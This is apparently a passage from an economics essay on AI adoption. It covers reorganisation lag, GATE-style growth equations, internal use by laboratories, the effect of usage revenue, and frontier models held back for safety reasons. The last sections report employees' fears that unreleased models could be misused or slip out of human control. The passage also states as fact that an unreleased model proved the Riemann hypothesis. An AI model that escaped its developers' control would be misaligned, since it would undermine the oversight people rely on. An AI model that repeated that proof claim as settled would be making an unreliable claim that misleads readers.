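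Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people and organisations limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from twelve years to nine, however cheap the tokens are. Kapoor and colleagues think regulators could make testing faster too, but that would take institutional reform.

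They also have evidence on AI's performance and use. In their tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected, although agents do very well on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Narayanan's slides cite an earlier estimate that American workers used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their work hours. The later figure of 6.3 per cent, for May 2026, is still low but well above that range.

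The opposing argument is that much of the reorganisation lag exists because earlier technologies did only part of a job, so firms had to redesign the rest of the work around the motor or the computer. An AI that could do a whole job might join a firm as a new employee does, reading the same files and answering to the same manager. In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo expects automated research to produce AIs that learn quickly and flexibly from all kinds of experience. Such an AI could learn a firm's routines on its own.

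AI that simply replaces labour could have a large effect even if firms never found a better way to organise themselves. During electrification, mills that replaced a steam engine with one large motor needed little reorganisation and gained little, but energy was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of most goods. Suppose a firm spends 2 per cent of its costs on energy and 40 per cent on office staff. Halving the energy bill saves 1 per cent of its costs, while AI that does all the office work at half the price saves 20 per cent, with no other changes.

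Some people who expect rapid change accept that today's models can't yet replace most workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that the models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but still expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The slow gains so far are therefore good evidence about current models, but not about how long firms would take to adopt an AI that learns on the job.

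Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan's answer to this argument. Narayanan thinks that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, but that people will keep the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". If so, firms will always have to organize work around a boundary between people and AI that will move as models improve.

Other critics accept part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that adoption is slow where safety matters and that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the claim that transformation will be rapid from the claim that superintelligence is near. The distinction is useful because someone can expect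 superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and still expect hospitals to change slowly.

The reorganisation lag will probably differ widely between kinds of work. Three years is plausible for a firm whose staff work entirely on computers and whose results are easy to check. It is much less plausible where the work depends on trials, construction or new laws.

### Adding adoption to a growth model

Erdil helped build GATE, a model of AI and economic growth that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025. In GATE, spending on chips and research increases the computing available to train AI, and better software makes that computing more effective. As training grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, provided there are also enough chips to run it. The economy then produces more and can invest more in AI.

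The model chooses how much to invest each year by weighing consumption now against output later. It includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand quickly. A common textbook formula for the total cost of an investment is

cost = I + (φ/2) × I²/K

where I is the investment, K is the existing stock and φ sets how costly haste is. If K is $1 trillion and φ is 2, investing $200 billion costs an extra $40 billion, while investing $400 billion costs an extra $160 billion. Paying by use does not remove these costs, because somebody still has to build the data centres. It could reduce the number of chips the economy needs, because suppliers pool their customers' demand.

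In its basic form, GATE has no first-use lag for metering to shorten. Once AI can do a task and there is enough computing to run it, the economy uses it. A forecaster who wanted to include metering could add an equation such as

dA/dt = θ(F − A)

where F is the share of tasks that AI on the market can do, A is the share that firms have handed over to it, and θ is the speed of adoption. The average delay is 1/θ years, and metering would raise θ.

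Suppose F is 40 per cent from the day of release. In the dated example, the average delays after release are 14, 12 and 5 years in the three cases. With those delays, firms would have handed over 20, 23 and 35 per cent of all tasks, respectively, after ten years. Without the delay, the modelled figure would be 40 per cent from the first day.

### Laboratories as their own customers

AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its software. The company was heavily using an unreleased model for coding and generating data in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

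A laboratory still incurs costs when it uses its own computing capacity. Suppose some capacity costs $400,000 to run and could earn $1 million in token sales. Using it for research costs the laboratory $400,000 if it would otherwise sit idle, but $1 million in lost sales if customers are waiting for it. A laboratory will accept that loss if it believes its research will soon be worth far more.

Internal use mainly brings the capability date forward. If it moved that date from 2028 to 2027, every date in the example would come one year earlier. The effect would be much larger if AI improved so much that firms could use it with little reorganisation. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year.

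Erdil doubts that software research can speed up so much without more chips. A simple equation shows what is at stake:

g = kR^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, A is its present level and R is the amount of research. The constant k sets the scale, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so R might rise in proportion to A. In that case, g is proportional to A^(λ−β).

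A tenfold improvement in software makes progress 1.6 times as fast if λ exceeds β by 0.2, but slows it by more than a third if β exceeds λ by 0.2. Research might also grow more slowly than A, because experiments need chips as well as researchers. Erdil gives a sustained software explosion a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, which somewhat supports Kokotajlo's estimate. How customers pay does not directly affect λ or β.

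### Usage revenue and the next model

Customers' payments can also speed up AI development by paying for more computing. Suppose a supplier earns $50 billion a year and has $15 billion left for training after running its models and paying its other costs. If usage billing raised all these sums by a fifth, it could spend $18 billion. If the computing needed for the next milestone would otherwise become available through fourfold growth each year, having 20 per cent more brings the milestone forward by

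ln 1.2 / ln 4 ≈ 0.13 years

or about seven weeks. Even if the training budget doubled, the gain would be only six months.

Metering can also slow investment, because suppliers recover the cost of their equipment only gradually, but AI companies can raise money from investors in the meantime. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its listing, so selling one per cent of the company at that price would raise $14 billion. Customers' use still matters, because investors presumably look at revenue when valuing the shares, but the company can spend investors' money years before customers have paid that much.

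### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Pricing can't shorten the adoption lag for a model that its maker won't sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believe this is possible. Others think the problems can be fixed, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

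Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it will keep all its future frontier models internal. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its staff could still misuse such a model or lose control of it.

A model may go unreleased even if its maker doesn't consider it dangerous. Anthropic told Axios in August that the model it was using internally was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell. Safety delays can also be short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that month because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. By early September, OpenAI was planning a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first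 to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A longer delay before release would outweigh any time that metering is likely to save. If the release lag in the example rose from one year to five, the full effect would arrive in 2045 instead of 2041, two years later than in the case where firms start slowly. Metered suppliers also lose sales every month they hold a model back. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

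A company could also sell what a withheld model produces without selling access to the model. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their most capable AI in-house and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Any mathematician can now build on that proof without paying to use the model, though only Anthropic's staff can use it to look for further proofs.
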